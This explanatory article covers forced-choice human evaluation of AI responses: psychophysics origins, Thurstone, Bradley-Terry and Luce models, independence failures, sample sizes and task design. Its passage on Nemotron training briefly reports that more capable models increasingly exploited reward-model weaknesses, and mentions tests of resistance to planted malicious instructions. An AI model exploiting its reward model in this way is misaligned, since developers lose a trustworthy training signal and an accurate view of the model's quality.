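# Forced-choice human evaluation of AI model responses: design, annotator expertise and the reliability of preference labels

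## What a forced-choice judgment is and where it is used

Forced-choice evaluation measures the quality of AI responses by having people choose between them, with no option to answer "neither" or "can't tell". Suppose a prompt asks for an explanation of why the sea is salty, suitable for a nine-year-old. One response has three short sentences about rivers washing salt out of rocks. The other has four paragraphs, mentions volcanic vents on the sea floor, and uses the word "evaporation" without explaining it. The annotator, the person judging the responses, reads both and chooses the short one.

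The dataset keeps very little of the annotator's judgment. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026), which collects human comparisons of plans for repairing damage done by a software agent, records each comparison as two candidates and a number y, where y is 1 if the annotator preferred candidate A and 0 if not. That number is a preference label. It is the same whether the annotator found the chosen response far better or had almost no preference. The label also omits the reason for the choice, such as length or an unexplained word, and doesn't show whether either response was accurate or good.

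Psychologists call the general format n-alternative forced choice (n-AFC), in which the judge must select one of n alternatives. The version with two alternatives, called 2AFC or pairwise comparison, is the usual form in AI evaluation. A task with a tie option, such as "about equal", is not strictly forced choice.

The reason for forbidding "I don't know" comes from experiments on perception. Someone looking for an extremely dim light may sincerely report never seeing it. But if asked whether the light was in the top or bottom half of the display, the same person can be right far more often than the 50% expected from guessing. The forced answer recovers information that people do not know they have. AI evaluators hope for a similar effect. An annotator who would call two responses equally good may still lean towards one, and that lean should show over many comparisons.

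### From weights to chatbots

The method goes back to Gustav Fechner, the founder of psychophysics, the study of how physical stimuli relate to sensations. The entry on signal detection theory in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science illustrates his 1860 proposal with two weights, of 20 and 18 grams. Each time a person lifts a weight, its felt heaviness equals a fixed average plus a normally distributed random error. The 18-gram weight therefore occasionally feels heavier, and a person who picks it on that trial is reporting a real sensation rather than guessing.

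This makes the errors useful, because their frequency shows how far apart the two sensations lie. Call the average sensations μ_A and μ_B, and let both vary independently with standard deviation σ. The probability of choosing A is then

P(A chosen) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / (σ√2)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If people pick the heavier weight 76% of the time, the averages lie about one standard deviation apart; at 92% they lie about two apart. Nobody has to put a number on a feeling. The scale comes entirely out of the choices.

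Fechner also used choices to study taste. In a study he published in 1876, he laid ten white rectangles of equal area on a black table and asked people which they liked best. They most often chose the one with golden-section proportions, roughly 1 to 1.618. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Aesthetics*, Fechner was wary of the result. Blue-collar workers liked the square just as much, and he suspected that his participants were influenced by a rectangle's resemblance to envelopes and books as well as by its shape. Later research has not supported a general preference for the golden ratio. Both of his worries, about who is choosing and what they base their choices on, also apply to AI preference data.

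In 1927 the American psychologist Louis Thurstone saw that Fechner's reasoning did not require a physical quantity. The share of a population that prefers Brand B to Brand A is enough to place the two brands on a psychological scale. AI evaluation relies on the same idea, since helpfulness has no physical unit either. The Bradley-Terry model, the standard way of scoring AI comparisons, has the same structure as Thurstone's model but uses a logistic curve instead of a normal one.

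Signal detection theory separates how well a person can tell two things apart from how readily that person gives a particular answer. Radar researchers developed it, and the psychologists Wilson Tanner and John Swets applied it to human judgment in 1954. The encyclopedia entry gives the example of two people in a memory test who see faces one at a time and must call each "old" or "new". One scores 84% correct and the other 74%, yet their memories are equally good. The lower scorer says "old" too readily, correctly identifying 98% of the old faces but mislabelling half the new ones. Showing two items together removes most of this bias, because judges no longer need their own threshold for how strong a signal must be. A harsh annotator and a lenient one can therefore pick the same winner. Other biases remain, including a tendency to favour a response because of its position.

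### Trials without a correct answer

Forced-choice judgments of AI responses differ from those in psychophysics because many prompts have no correct answer against which to check the annotator's choice. An experimenter who asks which of two weights is heavier can check the answer with a balance. Anderson (2015), in *Teaching signal detection theory with pseudoscience*, writes that signal detection theory applies wherever one can compare the response with the actual presence or absence of the target. Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, note that users' requests range from "When was Netflix founded?" to "What should I name my child?" An annotator who picks a response with the wrong founding year over one with the right year has made a mistake, but it is hard to say what would count as a mistake in choosing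 between two lists of baby names.

Preference labels have no answer key, so their "error rate" has to be measured against other annotators' choices, an expert's verdict, or the same annotator's choice on another day, and these can differ.

A split vote is also ambiguous. If 70% of labels favour response A, the split may come from fluctuations in each person's sensations, as in Fechner's account of the weights, or from steady differences between people, as Thurstone's account of the brands allows. A dataset with one label per pair cannot distinguish the two. Research on aesthetic judgment suggests that stable differences between people can be large. When many observers rate the same images, some of them repeatedly, researchers can remove each observer's inconsistency and estimate how much of the remaining variation is shared taste. The *Empirical Aesthetics* entry puts the shared part at about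 50% for the attractiveness of faces and only 10% for abstract art. Most requests to a chatbot are probably less a matter of taste than abstract art is, but it would be rash to treat every minority vote as noise.

Forced choice produces a label whether or not the annotator has a preference. Phillips, Norman and Beers (2010), in *Fechner's Aesthetics Revisited*, showed each of 200 people a sheet of ten computer-generated shapes with a granite texture and asked for the most attractive one, a ten-alternative forced-choice (10-AFC) task with no right answer. Nobody refused or complained that the task was impossible, though some deliberated for a long time. The choices were far from random, with the two most complex shapes drawing the most votes, followed by the simplest, so choices can be meaningful even without a correct answer. But the participants' compliance is poor evidence that they all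 had a favourite before they were asked.

Forced-choice judgments can hide indifference. *Mind the Gap* (2026) asked 24 language models which of two values they put first and allowed them to answer "equal preference" or "depends". These neutral answers made up between 48.2% and 100% of responses, depending on the model. A strict binary format would have recorded all of them as definite preferences. Human annotators may well give fewer neutral answers.

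### What the labels are for

Developers use preference labels in three main ways, of which training is the most consequential. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first collect comparisons between responses. They then use these labels to train a reward model, a separate model that predicts which response people would choose, usually by giving each response a score. Finally, they adjust the language model by trial and error so that its responses earn higher scores. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, describes the same sequence. People need to judge only a limited set of pairs, because the reward model can then score any number of new responses. Some later methods, such as direct preference optimisation, train the language model directly on the preference labels, without a separate reward model.

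People also use preference labels to rank systems. On public leaderboards such as Arena, visitors vote between the answers of two unnamed models, and the site turns the votes into a ranking. Researchers run smaller comparisons of the same kind to test new methods. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) reports that people preferred its model's creative writing to the base model's 70.5% of the time. The model's training used no human preference data, so the human choices were used only for evaluation.

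The remaining use of forced-choice judgments is to check automated evaluators. An LLM judge is a language model that compares or scores responses in place of a person, and a natural way to test one is to see whether its verdicts match human ones. Developers test reward models in much the same way. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) lists the label sources for several benchmarks for such tests, and they vary a lot. JudgeBench relies on verifiable correctness, RewardBench 2 mixes human labels with verified answers and the verdicts of LLM judges, and the labels in WQ-LMArena, a benchmark of general writing, come from a single human. When a judge disagrees with a single person's choice, it may be wrong, or its verdict may match what most people would have chosen.

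Human comparisons are no longer the only training signal used after a model's initial training on text. Developers prefer to check results with a program where they can. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, recommends making a task verifiable whenever possible, because a program that runs the tests or compares the final number returns the same score every time and costs almost nothing to run, whereas a learned reward model is only an approximation with errors that training can exploit. Developers can also replace the human annotator with a language model, an approach called AI feedback.

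NVIDIA combined these signals in developing *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025). Its developers used programs to check whether an output matched a required format and whether an agent had left a database in the right state. They used an LLM judge to assess whether the model had followed subtle instructions over several turns. To use human comparisons, they trained a reward model on the HelpSteer3 dataset and a subset of 140,000 Arena votes, along with synthetic safety data. The reward model reads a conversation and two responses, writes out the strengths and weaknesses of each, and then gives each a helpfulness score from 1 to 5. It also ranks the pair on a scale from 1 (response 1 far superior) to 6 (response 2 far superior). This scale records some of the strength of preference that a simple choice between two responses would lose, but it is still forced-choice because it has no midpoint.

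The training formula for that reward model penalizes it according to how far its scores and ranking fall from the recorded ones, which the report calls "ground-truth". Training therefore treats the recorded label as the correct answer, even though matters of preference may not have correct answers. During RLHF, the language model wrote 16 responses to each of 128 prompts per batch. The reward model, trained on these labels, compared each response with the next one in a circle, making 2,048 comparisons per batch without human involvement. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reused the same training data for another model, so any systematic bias in the original choices could have affected both models.

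By June 2026, human feedback had a more specialised role. NVIDIA's developers trained more than ten teacher models for *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), each for its own domain, and distilled them into one. The reward came from hidden tests for software engineering, and from a deterministic checker for resistance to malicious instructions planted in documents. RLHF was the main method for the chat teacher, and it also helped preserve response quality in the teacher for instruction-following and factuality. The developers found that larger and more capable models increasingly exploited weaknesses in the reward model, so they built a bigger one.

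NVIDIA publishes more detail than most developers, and its recipe may not be typical. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists preference data used during reinforcement learning. Its system card for the earlier Claude Opus 4.8, as excerpted by ConductAtlas, mentions workers who help improve its models through "preference selection". Developers still seem to use human choices where no program can determine which response is better, which is also where those choices are hardest to check.

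### Reliability and validity

A label's reliability is whether it would be the same if the same annotator judged again next month, or if another annotator from the same pool judged instead. Its validity is whether it measures what the evaluator intended to measure. *Validity Without Ground Truth* (2026) takes this distinction from stated-preference economics, which asks people what they would pay for goods with no market price, such as clean air. Its test of reliability is "Does the answer survive repetition?" One of its tests of validity is whether the values people state match what they actually pay.

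For the two explanations of why the sea is salty, an evaluator can test reliability easily by showing the pair again to the same person or to someone else. Validity is harder to test. If the evaluator wanted to know which response a nine-year-old would understand, an adult's choice is a prediction about a child. The closest thing to a direct test would be to read both explanations to some children and question them afterwards. Evaluators rarely have such evidence.

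High reliability does not guarantee validity. Annotators who always pick the longer response will be perfectly consistent, individually and as a group, but their labels will measure length even if the evaluator wanted to measure accuracy. Collecting more labels per pair helps when annotators make independent errors, because those errors tend to cancel out. When annotators share a wrong criterion, more labels only give a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity.

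## Turning choices into scores, and how many choices are needed

Evaluators turn preference labels into scores by assuming a model of how annotators choose. They usually use a random-utility model, which extends Fechner's account of how people compare weights to any number of responses. Each response has a fixed score u, its average appeal to the annotator pool, and gives the annotator an impression u + X, where X is random noise. The annotator picks the response with the largest impression. When the labels come from many people, X also includes their differences in taste.

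How far apart two scores must lie to produce a given win rate depends on the shape of the noise.

### Thurstone's model

Thurstone, like Fechner, assumed normally distributed noise. If its standard deviation serves as the unit, then a single number, d′ ("d-prime"), gives the distance between the average impressions of two responses. Fechner's formula for two weights then shortens to

P(A chosen) = Φ(d′/√2).

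*Confidence is detection-like in high-dimensional spaces* (2024) derives the same formula for a perceptual task. As with the weights, a d′ of 1 gives a win rate of about 76%.

The formula for n responses takes one more step. Suppose one response lies d′ above the others, which are all level. Fix its impression at some value x, which occurs with density φ(x − d′), where φ is the normal density. Each rival falls below x with probability Φ(x), so all n − 1 of them do so with probability Φ(x)^(n−1). Adding up over every possible x gives

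P(best chosen) = ∫ φ(x − d′) Φ(x)^(n−1) dx.

For larger n, the integral has to be evaluated by computer. Hacker and Ratcliff (1979) did this for up to 1,000 alternatives in *A revised table of d' for M-alternative forced choice*, because the table psychologists had been using was sometimes wrong in the first decimal place. At d′ = 1, the best of four responses wins about 55% of the time.

Psychologists call this probability "accuracy". When there is no correct answer, it is the chance of picking the AI response with the highest average appeal.

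Annotators tell the responses apart equally well in both cases, since d′ is the same, even though the win rate drops from 76% to 55%. Guessing alone would yield 50% with two responses and 25% with four. Win rates from tasks with different numbers of options are therefore comparable only after conversion to a common scale. A 55% win rate corresponds to a d′ of about 1 against three equally good rivals, but only 0.18 against a single rival.

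### Bradley-Terry and Luce

The Bradley-Terry model follows from a different noise distribution, the Gumbel or double exponential. It looks like a lopsided bell with a long right tail, and its cumulative distribution is exp(−e^(−x)). *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment* (Yellott, 1977) gives a short proof of the choice probabilities that result when annotators pick the largest of several impressions with this noise.

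The proof is easier to follow with alarm clocks. Convert each score u into a positive number v = e^u, and give each response a clock that rings after a random, exponentially distributed time, at an average rate of v rings per minute. A change of variables shows that the response with the largest impression is the one whose clock rings first. The chance that a particular clock rings first is its share of the total rate:

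P(i chosen) = v_i / (v_1 + v_2 + … + v_n).

This is Luce's choice rule, which the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed in 1959 from an axiom about choice probabilities, with no mention of noise. With two options it becomes the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A chosen) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(u_A − u_B))).

The log-odds that A beats B are then u_A − u_B. If A wins 76% of the time, the odds are 0.76 to 0.24, or 3.17 to 1, so u_A − u_B is the natural logarithm of 3.17, about 1.15. Leaderboards often show the same quantity on the Elo scale, borrowed from chess, where 400 points correspond to a tenfold change in the odds. A's lead is then 400 × log₁₀(3.17), or about 200 points. Only differences matter on either scale. Adding 100 points to every system's score would not change any predictions, so a score of 1,400 can only be interpreted relative to the other systems' scores.

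For pairs, the noise distribution the evaluator assumes makes little difference. Suppose A beats B 76% of the time and B beats C 76% of the time. Thurstone's model adds the two distances to get d′ = 2 and predicts that A beats C 92% of the time. Bradley-Terry multiplies the odds and predicts 91%. Telling these predictions apart would take a very large experiment. Most evaluators use Bradley-Terry because the arithmetic is simpler.

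The models' predictions differ more as the number of options grows. In the table below, one response beats each rival in 76% of pairwise comparisons, and the rivals are equally matched.

| Options shown | Chance level | Best chosen, Thurstone | Best chosen, Luce |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 76% | 76% |
| 3 | 33% | 63% | 61% |
| 4 | 25% | 55% | 51% |
| 10 | 10% | 34% | 26% |

Yellott also proved that noise distributions other than the Gumbel can reproduce the Bradley-Terry predictions for pairs, but only the Gumbel gives Luce's rule when people choose among three options. So even a perfect fit to pairwise data is no evidence that Luce's rule will describe choices among three or more options.

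### Fitting the scores

Fitting a Bradley-Terry model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. These scores minimize the total penalty, to which each label adds log(1 + e^(−g)), where g is the chosen response's score minus the rejected response's score. If the chosen response leads by 1.15, the penalty is about 0.27. If the rejected response leads by 1.15, it is about 1.43. Leaderboards fit one score per system. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that reward models use the same penalty. In a reward model, a neural network computes the score from the text.

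Unlike a plain win rate, a fitted score accounts for the strength of a system's opponents. A system that has faced only weak opponents may win 80% of its comparisons and still be worse than one that wins half of its comparisons against strong opponents. Fitted scores also predict results between systems that were never compared, as with A and C above.

Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk (2017), in *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments*, describe the practical difficulties, mostly with examples from image quality. If each annotator compares every pair of n systems on k prompts, each must make n(n − 1)k/2 judgments, or 2,250 for ten systems and 50 prompts. Many of these are nearly useless because the outcome is obvious in advance. Scoring depends on disagreement between annotators, just as Fechner's scale depended on people's errors in comparing weights. When every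 annotator prefers A to B, the data fit both a moderate lead and an enormous one, and the most probable lead is infinite. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk add a prior, a mild statistical assumption that holds the estimate down, and advise comparing systems that are close enough for annotators to disagree. If the evaluator knows the likely order of the systems in advance, comparing neighbours in that order is enough.

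### Picking one of four, or ranking them all

When each trial shows n responses, the chance level is 1/n, so showing more responses makes a lucky guess less likely to pass for a real preference. In perception experiments, this can save a lot of time. In *Two choices good, four choices better* (Vancleef, Read and colleagues, 2018), 49 children chose between two patches of dots and 43 others chose among four, looking for the patch that stood out in depth. Thirty trials with four patches measured a child's depth vision about as precisely as 60 trials with two. Each four-patch trial took slightly longer because the children had more patches to scan, but the session was still shorter.

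The saving probably doesn't carry over fully to chatbot responses, because a child can scan four patches of dots at a glance, but an annotator has to read four answers. A pick between two responses carries at most one bit of information and a pick among four at most two, so the maximum is half a bit per response read in both cases. Even ignoring reading time, the gain can be modest. *d' and variance of d' for four-alternative forced choice (4-AFC)*, written for food tasters, reports that the four-option test has only slightly more statistical power than tests with two or three options at a given d′.

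A single pick also records only part of what an annotator could report after reading all the responses. Choosing A from a set of four shows that A beats B, C and D, but not how those three compare with each other. A full ranking gives the order within all six pairs and carries up to 4.6 bits of information.

The Plackett-Luce model extends Luce's rule to rankings by treating them as repeated picks. The annotator chooses the best of the set, then the best of what remains, and so on. If four responses have v values of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the probability of ranking them in exactly that order is

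4/10 × 3/6 × 2/3 ≈ 0.13,

compared with 0.04 for each of the 24 possible orders if the responses were level. In terms of the alarm clocks, the ranking is the order in which they ring.

Halpern and colleagues note that developers often convert a ranking of K responses into K(K − 1)/2 pairwise labels instead of fitting this model directly. OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, a 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT. Its annotators ranked four to nine responses to a prompt, so each ranking became 6 to 36 pairs. If the Plackett-Luce model holds, the conversion doesn't bias the scores, because the chance that A's clock rings before B's is v_A/(v_A + v_B) however many other clocks are running.

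But the 36 pairs are not independent, because the eight comparisons between neighbours in the ranking determine all the others. An annotator who wrongly thinks that a response contains an error, and moves it from first place to last, reverses all eight pairs that include it. When OpenAI's developers shuffled the pairs together with the rest of the data, the reward model overfitted after a single pass, so they processed all the pairs from one ranking as a single unit. Error bars calculated as if 36 people had each judged one pair will be much too narrow.

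### When the other responses matter

Luce's rule implies independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), which means that the ratio of two options' choice probabilities stays the same whatever other options are available. If people choose A twice as often as B when those are the only options, then under the rule they still choose A twice as often as B when C is added.

Luce's rule fails when two options are near-duplicates. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a system that guesses people's favourite pet. Half the population prefers "dog" and half prefers "cat". If "feline" is added with the same score, Luce's rule gives each word a third of the choices. But dog lovers have no reason to change their minds, so "dog" should keep its half, and "cat" and "feline" should get a quarter each.

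The distortion can reverse a ranking. Suppose that 60% of annotators prefer a short explanation of why the sea is salty and 40% prefer a long one. If they choose among one long explanation and two short ones with almost the same wording, the people who want a short answer split evenly, so each short explanation gets 30% and the long one gets 40%. Luce's rule then puts the long explanation ahead of either short one by ln(4/3), or 0.29. In a pairwise comparison, the short explanation would have led by ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. Xu and colleagues use the same numbers in a thought experiment of their own.

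They also tested the effect on a reward model built on a small version of Google's PaLM 2. The prompt was always "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" GPT-3.5 tended to answer briefly and GPT-4 more informatively. GPT-4 also simulated the annotators, with instructions that led it to choose an informative answer about 70% of the time. When each training example contained one answer from each model, the reward model picked the preferred answer in about 70% of test pairs. When each example contained one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers, its accuracy fell below 50%, because the three similar answers split 70% of the choices, about 23% each, while the GPT-3.5 answer still received 30%. The experiment used only one prompt and no human annotators, but the effect follows from simple arithmetic and should also occur with people.

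A full ranking would have avoided this reversal. The 60% who like short explanations would rank both short ones above the long one, so each short explanation would beat the long one by 60 to 40 in the resulting pairs.

Duplicate options do no harm if every option has the same number of copies. Yellott describes someone choosing between coffee, tea and milk, first with one cup of each and then with several identical cups of each. The chance of choosing coffee should presumably stay the same, and under Luce's rule it does. Duplicates cause problems when some options have more copies than others, which is common when a language model writes the candidates, because it tends to produce many paraphrases of its most probable answer.

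Collecting only pairwise comparisons makes the problem milder without removing it. Halpern and colleagues explain why, using a result from voting theory. When the fitted scores are free to take any value, they rank responses by their average win rate against whatever else is in the pool. This is the Borda count, a voting method from the 18th century. A small example shows what can happen. Half of the annotators rank three responses in the order A, B, C. Another tenth rank them A, C, B, and the remaining 40% B, C, A. The pairwise results are then:

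- A beats B 60% of the time
- A beats C 60% of the time
- B beats C 90% of the time

60% of the annotators like A best, and A beats each rival. But A's average win rate is 60%, while B's is 65%, because B does so well against C. With equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, the Bradley-Terry fit ranks B first and predicts that B beats A about 54% of the time, when the true figure is 40%. Without C in the pool, the fit would have ranked A first.

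*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) produced this kind of reversal by training a model on synthetic preferences. With two options, the model almost always gave the one that the majority preferred. After a third option was added to the data, it almost always gave the other of the original two.

Each additional paraphrase of C gives B another easy opponent and increases B's lead over A. Exact duplicates are simple to remove, but *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) points out that two responses from a language model are seldom identical and may differ only by a synonym. It finds that no method of removing duplicates before training makes the standard fitting method robust to near-copies.

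B may still be the right winner. The Borda count favors responses that few people dislike, and only the tenth of people who ranked the responses A, C, B put B last. A company that wants one answer for everyone may prefer a broadly acceptable response to one that 40% of people rank last. But the evaluator should know that this preference comes from the fitting method. Reducing the votes on each pair to a single majority label before fitting, as Halpern and colleagues report that many developers do, seems minor but can change the winner. The ranking then depends on how many head-to-head contests each response wins, so A comes first because it wins both of its contests.

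Cyclic preferences cause another kind of failure. Suppose a third of annotators rank three responses A > B > C, another third rank them B > C > A, and the rest rank them C > A > B. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle. The best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three responses the same score and predicts a 50% win rate for every pair, just as it would if annotators had no preferences.

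One person's preferences can also form a cycle. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk attribute such cycles to items with more than one relevant quality, where different qualities decide different comparisons. Suppose an annotator chooses the more accurate response when the difference in accuracy is plain, and otherwise the shorter one. Response A is the most accurate and the longest, C is the least accurate and the shortest, and B is in between on both. If the difference in accuracy is plain only between A and C, the annotator prefers B to A and C to B for brevity, but A to C for accuracy. Such a cycle can appear in a dataset only if the same person judges all three pairs.

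Even without cycles, a single scale can fail because some pairs are easier to compare than others. Suppose that 95% of annotators choose a response without a typo over the same response with one, and that the version with the typo wins half the time against a completely different response. Any model with one score per response would then predict that the corrected version beats the different response 95% of the time too. It is hard to believe that removing a typo would settle such a close choice. Annotators agree on the correction because it is easy to see, and their agreement is weak evidence of how much it matters.

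These complications matter less when two systems are compared over many prompts. The evaluator can report the share of comparisons that each system won, but still needs to check whether that share differs from one half by more than chance would explain.

### How many judgments are enough

The preference margin δ is the distance between a system's true win rate and one half. If the true win rate is 56%, δ is 0.06. With n independent judgments, the observed win rate varies around the true one with a standard deviation of about 1/(2√n), as long as the true win rate is fairly close to one half.

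The usual test at the 5% level declares a difference when the observed win rate lies more than 1.96 standard deviations from one half. If the true win rate lay exactly at that threshold, the test would succeed only half the time. To succeed 90% of the time, which statisticians call 90% power, the true win rate must lie a further 1.28 standard deviations out. So δ has to equal 3.24 standard deviations:

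δ = 3.24 / (2√n), and therefore n ≈ 2.63 / δ².

Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, applies this formula to comparisons between language models. In his example, a system wins 56% of a pilot comparison, and confirming a lead of that size takes 2.63/0.06², or about 731 judgments. The calculation leaves out ties, so all of these judgments must be decisive. In the closest Arena contests, about a fifth of the votes were ties, so getting 731 decisive judgments would take about 930 votes.

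Halving a system's margin over 50% quadruples the number of judgments needed to detect it. Detecting a 53% win rate takes about 2,900 judgments and a 51% win rate about 26,000, while the 76% win rate from earlier takes only about 40. Measuring how much better a system is takes much more data than detecting that it is better. A 56% win rate is a lead of 42 Elo points, but after 731 judgments the 95% confidence interval would still run from about 52% to 60%, or from 17 to 67 Elo points.

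A failure to find a difference can therefore mean very little. If the true win rate is 56%, a test with 500 judgments would miss the difference almost a quarter of the time, and a test with 50 would miss it about seven times out of eight. A developer who tests a small improvement on 50 pairs and finds no difference has little reason to conclude that people can't tell the two versions apart.

Lee recommends a pilot of 30 to 100 decisive judgments to estimate the margin before fixing the budget. This is sensible for spotting large differences, but a pilot is a poor guide to small ones. If a system wins 28 of 50 pilot comparisons, the 95% interval for its true win rate runs from about 42% to 70%. That range includes both 70%, where 66 judgments would have been enough, and 50%, where no number would be because there is no difference to detect. It may be better to budget for the smallest difference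 that would change a decision.

Lee examined 34 pairs of models on Chatbot Arena (now called Arena), each with at least 200 decisive votes, and 15 pairs from MT-Bench, a benchmark with a fixed set of prompts and structured tasks. The table lists the margins and the number of judgments each would need.

| Position among the pairs | Arena margin | Judgments needed | MT-Bench margin | Judgments needed |
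|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.321 | 26 | 0.285 | 32 |
| 25th percentile | 0.190 | 73 | 0.187 | 75 |
| 10th percentile | 0.082 | 395 | 0.047 | 1,175 |

Most of these pairs were lopsided. A margin of 0.321 is a win rate of 82%, which a few dozen judgments can establish. Close pairs need many more. Six of the 34 Arena pairs had margins of 0.10 or less. A margin of 0.10 needs 263 judgments, and the median of those six, 0.072, needs 506. Three of the 15 MT-Bench pairs were similarly close, and their median margin of 0.037 needs 1,878 judgments. Developers who compare successive versions of one model presumably see small margins much more often than these comparisons between different models suggest.

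The table shows smaller margins on MT-Bench than on Arena at all three points, although Lee presents them as larger and argues that curated prompts make differences easier to detect. With only 15 pairs, the uncertainty is too large to support a difference in either direction. Better evidence for Lee's argument is that, for pairs of models in both datasets, preferences varied about 1.5 times as much from prompt to prompt on Arena as on MT-Bench. A fixed set of similar tasks may well produce more consistent verdicts, but those verdicts apply to a narrower range of uses.

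The same problem appears outside chat. On BigCodeArena, where people can run two models' code before voting, 27 of 66 model pairs had estimated margins of 0.10 or less. Being able to run the code evidently didn't make most contests easy. The count of 27 is rough, though, because Lee included pairs with as few as ten decisive votes, far too few to estimate a margin precisely.

### Spending the budget cleverly

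If two systems differ mainly on some types of prompts, an evaluator might save money by finding and concentrating on those prompts. Lee studied a two-stage version of this, in which the evaluator first collects a few judgments on every type of prompt, then spends the rest of the budget on the types with the largest apparent margins between the systems.

He proved that when the difference is spread evenly over prompt types, no scheme does substantially better than sampling each type in proportion to how common it is, so money spent on screening is wasted. Concentrating on a few types helps only when they hold a disproportionate share of the signal, measured by the squared margins. His rule of thumb is that the retained types should hold at least one and a half times their proportional share. For example, the top fifth of prompt types should account for at least 30% of the signal.

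The two-stage scheme helped little when replayed on existing votes. On Arena, it did not raise the chance of detecting a difference on average, and sometimes lowered it. On MT-Bench, it raised the average chance from 6.7% to 8.1%, but most of the gain came from a few pairs.

Because the scheme squares the margins, it discards their direction. If one system is better at code and the other at poetry, the scheme can find a strong difference on both types of prompt even though users overall are evenly split. A win rate on prompts selected for their large margins also no longer estimates the win rate on ordinary traffic. The scheme is therefore better suited to finding out whether two systems differ anywhere than to deciding which one to release.

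The case for adaptive methods is stronger for choosing which systems to compare than for choosing prompts. When ranking twenty systems, it makes sense to stop comparing the best with the worst after a few votes and use the remaining budget to compare systems that rank close together, as Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk recommend.

### Why repeated judgments count for less

The formula n ≈ 2.63/δ² assumes that the judgments are independent. Suppose one person supplies all 731. If that person likes brief answers and system A is brief, A will win most of the comparisons, but we will have measured only that person's taste precisely. Similarly, if 731 people judge the same pair of responses to a single prompt, we will learn which response people prefer, but little about how the two systems compare on other prompts.

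Statisticians describe such dependence with the intra-cluster correlation ρ, which measures how much two judgments from the same cluster resemble each other beyond what the overall win rate would lead one to expect. A cluster can be all the judgments by one annotator or all those on one prompt. If each cluster contains k judgments, a total of N judgments is worth only

N / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Suppose that each annotator judges 20 pairs and ρ is 0.05. The denominator is then 1.95, and an evaluator who needs 731 independent judgments has to collect about 1,430, from 72 annotators. If five people judge each prompt and ρ is 0.3, the denominator is 2.2 and the requirement rises to about 1,600.

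Adding more judgments within one cluster eventually stops helping, because together they can never be worth more than 1/ρ independent ones. Lee gives an extreme case in which all judgments come from a single cluster and a margin of 0.05 requires 1,051 independent judgments. If ρ is 0.0001, the evaluator needs 1,174 judgments. If ρ is 0.001, the judgments are worth at most 1,000 independent ones, so the evaluator cannot reach that margin.

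Lee concludes that correlation is negligible in the Arena data, because allowing for it within prompts left the error bars practically unchanged. But over 99.9% of the prompts appeared only once for a given pair of models, so there were hardly any repeated judgments in which to detect correlation. The check also didn't group votes by voter. If some visitors voted many times and had consistent tastes, the Arena votes provide less information than the same number of independent votes would.

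For a fixed number of labels, spreading them over as many prompts and annotators as possible usually gives the most precise estimate of an overall win rate. But if each prompt gets only one label, the evaluator cannot check whether a second annotator would have agreed with the first.

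## Setting up the task: prompts, order, instructions and ties

More judgments make a win rate more precise, but the win rate also depends on the task. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (Sencar, Beka and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of an Arabic and English language model, one of which had extra training on answers grounded in Islamic ethics and law. Three senior scholars wrote 50 test questions each, and all three then judged the answers to all 150. With the same models and judges throughout, the version with extra training won 80% of the judgments on one scholar's questions, 41% on another's and 33% on the third's.

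### Choosing prompts and pairs

An evaluator can collect prompts from real users or have people write them for the purpose. For the human evaluation in *Command A* (2025), a technical report on the model of the same name, the AI company Cohere had its annotators write most of the prompts from scratch. It did so because a new model can need several thousand Arena votes before its score is reliable, and because Arena visitors tend to write prompts on simple topics. The new prompts were also unlikely to have been in competing models' training data. Cohere measured a prompt's complexity by counting its separate demands, so a request for a summary scores 1 and a request for a summary of a certain length scores 2.

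About 800 prompts remained after automatic filtering, of which 350 were general, 150 required reasoning or mathematics, and 300 were about code. Command A won 47% of the general comparisons against GPT-4.5 Preview, 38% of those about code and 31% of those about reasoning, or about 41% overall. The two models would have looked almost level on general prompts alone, so the overall figure depends on how many prompts of each kind Cohere chose to include. Cohere also used one of its own earlier models to filter the prompts, which may have favoured its style of task.

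Evaluators can also pick the prompts on which two systems' responses differ most. Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Which Prompts Make The Difference?*, give the example of asking for a sentence that uses the words "kitchen", "sit" and "table". One response has a man sitting at a table in a kitchen, and the other has the kitchen sitting at the table. Annotators can quickly choose between these, but they would probably call two sensible sentences a tie. To find such pairs automatically, the researchers measured the divergence between the probabilities that each model assigned to the words of its own response. Among the fifth of prompts with the largest divergence, ties were up to 54% less common than in a random sample.

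The models tested were small, with 3 to 12 billion parameters, and current models rarely make mistakes as obvious as those in the kitchen example. A win rate on selected prompts also doesn't describe ordinary use. If model A is better on a tenth of prompts and equal on the rest, a test built from that tenth will greatly exaggerate how often a user would notice a difference.

### What annotators see

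Most evaluators label the responses "A" and "B" and hide which system wrote which, so that a company's reputation can't influence the choice. They may also need to hide an automatic scorer's ratings and preferred response, as *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) did. The responses themselves can reveal which system wrote them, for example when a model introduces itself by name.

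Some irrelevant differences between responses can't be hidden from annotators, so they have to be matched. *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (Anand, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) compared seven text-to-speech systems in ten Indian languages. It paired only voices of the same gender, because a listener who prefers women's voices might otherwise choose a system just because its voice was female.

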